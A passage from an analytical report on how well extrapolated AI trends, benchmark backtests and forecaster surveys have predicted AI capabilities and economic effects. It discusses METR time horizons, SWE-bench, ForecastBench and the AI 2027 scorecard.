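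The results of Demirer and colleagues suggest that only a small part of a gain in code reaches users. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 741% and 20%. On a logarithmic scale, releases rose 8% as much as lines of code with autocomplete and 9% as much with agents. If this ratio persists, each doubling of code will add only about 6% to releases. Two generations of tools are too few to establish that it will, and the ratio could change if agents also review and release software.

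### Three explanations of the gap

Results in use can fall short of benchmark gains because AI is less capable at the target work than at the benchmark tasks, because its effects take time, or because the outcome depends only weakly on capability. All three can be true at once, but each affects a forecast differently.

Weaker capability means that AI fails more often at real tasks than at benchmark tasks. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asks why people still write their own emails when models can supposedly do hour-long tasks. He answers that many emails depend on earlier conversations and personal preferences that the model doesn't know, and that real work often needs success rates far above 50%. In a discussion of the essay, Kwa predicted that benchmarks closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor but that performance on them would improve at similar rates,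 which would mean a fixed delay. Another participant expected slower improvement.

If the delay is in use, the AI is already good enough, but people have yet to adopt it, learn to use it or reorganise their work. Output would then keep rising for a while even if AI companies released no new models. The growing gains in the study by He and colleagues fit this explanation, but better models could also explain them. In METR's first trial, by contrast, software developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

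When an outcome depends only weakly on capability, better models and more experience improve it little until something else changes, such as the number of reviewers or the demand for new apps. The small rise in releases is the best evidence for this explanation. If this explanation is right, output will not catch up with the benchmark after a few years unless AI also takes over the work that limits output.

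A company could test all three by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Give some teams a newer model and keep everything else the same | The AI completes more tasks and output rises soon afterwards | Weaker capability |
| Keep some teams on the old model for a year | Their output keeps rising | Delay |
| Give some teams more reviewers | Output rises more than it does with a newer model | Weak response |

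Choosing the teams at random would separate the effect of better models from the effect of experience, which He and colleagues could not do. The company should measure finished products as well as pull requests. It should also hold the standard of review constant, because otherwise it could mistake less checking for higher productivity. Finally, it should record which tasks people keep for themselves, since an agent's success rate covers only the tasks they give it.

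METR's recruitment problems suggest that few developers will accept a year with an old model. A company could instead give all its teams the new model over a few months, in random order, and use the teams still waiting as a control group. This test could measure the immediate effect of a better model, but it would be too short to measure gains that take nine months to appear.

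## How have earlier extrapolations turned out?

Some of the dates for which forecasters projected AI trends have now passed, so those projections can be compared with the results. This comparison tests predictive validity, which is whether a trend forecasts outcomes outside the data used to fit it. A close fit to old data does not test this, because an analyst who already knows the data can choose a start date and formula that suit it.

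### Backtesting

Analysts can test a forecasting method without waiting for new results. In a backtest, they hide all data after some date, fit the trend to the rest, predict the hidden results and measure the error. They then do the same with simple baselines, such as assuming no change. A forecast that misses by 5 points is poor if assuming no change misses by 2.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth.

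Each method starts from either release date or training compute. One-step methods use an S-shaped curve to convert it directly into a benchmark score. Two-step methods first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then convert that into a score. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other is the first principal component, the single number that best summarises a model's results on several benchmarks. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

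| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best of the six methods had about a third less error than extending scores directly from release dates. But the comparison didn't include a forecast of no change, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show that any of them is worth using. Luck probably also explains part of the best method's lead, because six methods were compared on so few frontier models. Some test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

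A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on any one of them. Owen (2024) reports that training compute could be used to predict models' overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, but not their performance on individual tasks. An employer who wants to know how well a model will do one kind of work has a problem closer to predicting performance on an individual task.

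### One year of the time horizon

In METR's January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes (95% confidence interval 32 to 106). Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. With the 207-day doubling time of Kwa and colleagues, the forecast for that date is:

60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours

The measured horizon was about 12 hours, 3.8 times as long as the forecast. The table compares this forecast with several others and gives the error of each in doublings.

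| Method | Forecast for February 2026 | Doublings too low |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 3.6 |
| Straight line in hours from GPT-4o (about 6 minutes in May 2024) | 2.1 hours | 2.5 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 3.2 hours | 1.9 |
| Doubling every 143 days, the rate for 2024 models | 5.3 hours | 1.2 |
| Doubling every 88.6 days, estimated in January 2026 | 15 hours | −0.3 |

The exponential trend's forecast was far off, but it was still closer than assuming a straight line or no change. The rate in the last row looks best only because METR estimated it after measuring models from most of the forecast year, so it isn't a fair comparison. Even the 207-day rate had a small advantage, because its fit included o3, which was released two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 143-day rate is a fair comparison, although forecasters in early 2025 had little reason to be confident that one year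 of data would predict better than six.

The two measured horizons come from different versions of METR's method, which could explain part of the miss. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the largest increase it reported in a model's horizon was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the forecast by that much gives 4.9 hours, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours. But starting from the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval gives 5.6 hours, so comparing these two models can't rule out measurement error.

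Results from more models make that explanation unlikely. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026), a paper on whether coding agents will lead companies to build software instead of buying it, fitted a trend to frontier models released in 2023 and 2024. All eight later frontier models were above the trend, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. The eight errors are related, because a frontier model has to be at least about as good as its predecessors, so once one model is far above the line, the next few will be too.

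Malo and colleagues also extended a newer trend, fitted to models since 2023, and projected a horizon of one work week (40 hours) around December 2026. The slower trend since 2019 gave a date of November 2027. METR's November update suggests that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached a horizon of about one work week, though on a different collection of tasks. If so, the newer trend's date was about three months too late, and the older trend's was more than a year too late.

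### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025 cover some of the same benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated trends in two steps, using release dates to predict Elo ratings and Elo ratings to predict benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a survey in which 421 people made forecasts about a year in advance. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

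| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | None | 40% | 40.7% |

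On Cybench, both sets of forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no change. On SWE-bench Verified, the comparison depends on the starting score. OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 71.7% while the survey was still open, and assuming no change from there would have been off by 9 points, only slightly more than the survey's error of 7 points. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions kept the score below 88%, but OpenAI's audit of the benchmark makes that explanation more plausible.

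Pimpale and colleagues' trend forecast for RE-Bench was far too low. They had only results from METR, which had made little effort to get the best out of the models. The final score also comes from a different setup and covers five of the seven tasks. The forecast was that the score would reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside that interval, but this is weak support for the forecast because the interval spans almost eight years.

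The survey's participants were well calibrated on benchmarks. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and across the five benchmarks an average of 81% of these ranges contained it. Forecasters who do well one year may still do poorly the next. Cotra came third in the survey, but her median guess of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 already looks too low.

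Earlier panels underestimated progress more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

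| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

General pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

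Across all 38 questions that had an answer, individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change or simply extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than trend extrapolation. This supports extrapolation, but only to a limited extent for AI, because the questions also covered climate technology and weapons, and the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the simple methods' success partly to slow-moving quantities and rare events that did not occur.

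A later panel made a similar error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on hard problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, solving five of the test's 15 problems. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20, and forecasters predicting the best score among many models have to allow for one of them getting lucky.

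The most successful projection concerns AI's ability to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower scores are better. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. A linear extrapolation implied that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

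An update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, moved the date to November 2026. It also projected parity in June on questions generated from datasets and in August on questions from prediction markets. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May and that one system now ranked above them on market questions.

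The straight-line extrapolation did well, but the criterion for overall parity was generous. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, but the systems could still be slightly worse. The institute had also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

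### Forecasts of effects in the world

The people who predicted benchmark scores well in Epoch AI's survey were less accurate about AI's effects. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 58% of the time for revenue and 73% for public concern.

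Part of the revenue error came from old data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, while it actually grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Participants had mixed results when forecasting the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise and a 65% chance that the model autonomy level would, and both rose. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, though the median probability was only 30%. Nobody could score the fourth forecast, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category.

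*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made dated predictions of both kinds. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concluded that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Quantity | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | One central path from the creators' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
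| 80% time horizon | The path on their published graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The time horizon has two grades because the published graph contained an error. The lower grade is a fairer assessment of what readers saw. The overall grade also depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which grew mostly as predicted.

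The scenario also scored poorly on how much AI speeds up AI research, but this score does not separate the starting level from later growth. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project (2026) explained that its estimate of the speedup in early 2025 had been too high because METR had not yet published its trial with programmers. Its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as the scenario's starting value. The group believes the speedup grew during the year, though nobody measured by how much.

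A forecast that matches one year's results can also miss the next year's by a wide margin. The path that was on pace in 2025 reaches an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks (120 hours) at the end of 2026. Malo and colleagues cite a horizon of 3.1 hours for a model released in April. Reaching 120 hours by December would take 5.3 doublings, or one about every 50 days, which is much faster than any rate METR has published.

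When predicting AI's effects, forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so no single correction would improve both forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that one reason for the poorer results is a lack of good data to extrapolate. The outcomes also depend on customers and public opinion, not just on the models.

Broader scorecards are hard to compare with these results. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities or a simple baseline for comparison, we can't tell whether the 48% hit rate reflects skill on hard questions or mediocre forecasting on easy ones. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It counts three as on track and one as wrong, and leaves the other four undecided.

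### What does a successful forecast show?

A trend that correctly predicts later scores on its own benchmark has passed a real but narrow test. It can predict well without identifying what causes progress. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, both two-step methods predicted better from release date than from training compute, even though release date is only a proxy for the changes developers make. The proxy will stop working if those changes speed up or slow down, and its past accuracy does not indicate when that will happen.

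Accurately forecasting benchmark scores also provides little evidence about transfer to other settings. Epoch AI's participants were almost exactly right about FrontierMath but wrong by a factor of two about revenue in the same year. Even someone who had known every benchmark score in advance would have needed a separate forecast of what customers would pay. To test transfer, a forecaster has to predict results in the target setting before anyone measures them.

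The extrapolation's miss for February 2026 is evidence against the 207-day doubling time, but not against exponential growth at a faster rate.

### How many independent tests are there?

Most of these records cover the same few years and similar models. If reasoning models raised scores on every benchmark in 2025, a forecaster who foresaw them would do well on all five in the survey, and one who didn't would do badly on all five. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent tests as:

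n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With five forecasts and an assumed correlation of 0.7, the effective number of independent forecasts is 1.3. The existing evidence therefore provides a handful of independent tests rather than dozens, and almost none of them cover more than three years.

People write about the trends that lasted and forget the ones that broke, so the surviving trends look more reliable than they are. Suppose analysts draw 100 trend lines, and each has a 50% chance of breaking each year. After five years, about three will still be intact. They will look dependable, though each still has a 50% chance of breaking in the sixth year. Analysts could avoid this bias by listing all their trends in advance and reporting on every one, including those for abandoned benchmarks. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February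 2026, a month before Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score to reach 90%, so their forecast may never be clearly confirmed or refuted.

Forecasts can also change what developers optimise. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Several survey participants predicted fast progress for this reason. A well-known projection could also draw effort to a benchmark if a company adopts the predicted score as a target. The forecast would then come true partly because people had read it, and the gain might be confined to the benchmark.

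Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Researchers could estimate it by keeping a second set of similar tasks secret, forecasting scores on both sets from the same earlier models, and checking whether scores exceed the forecast by more on the public set than on the secret one.
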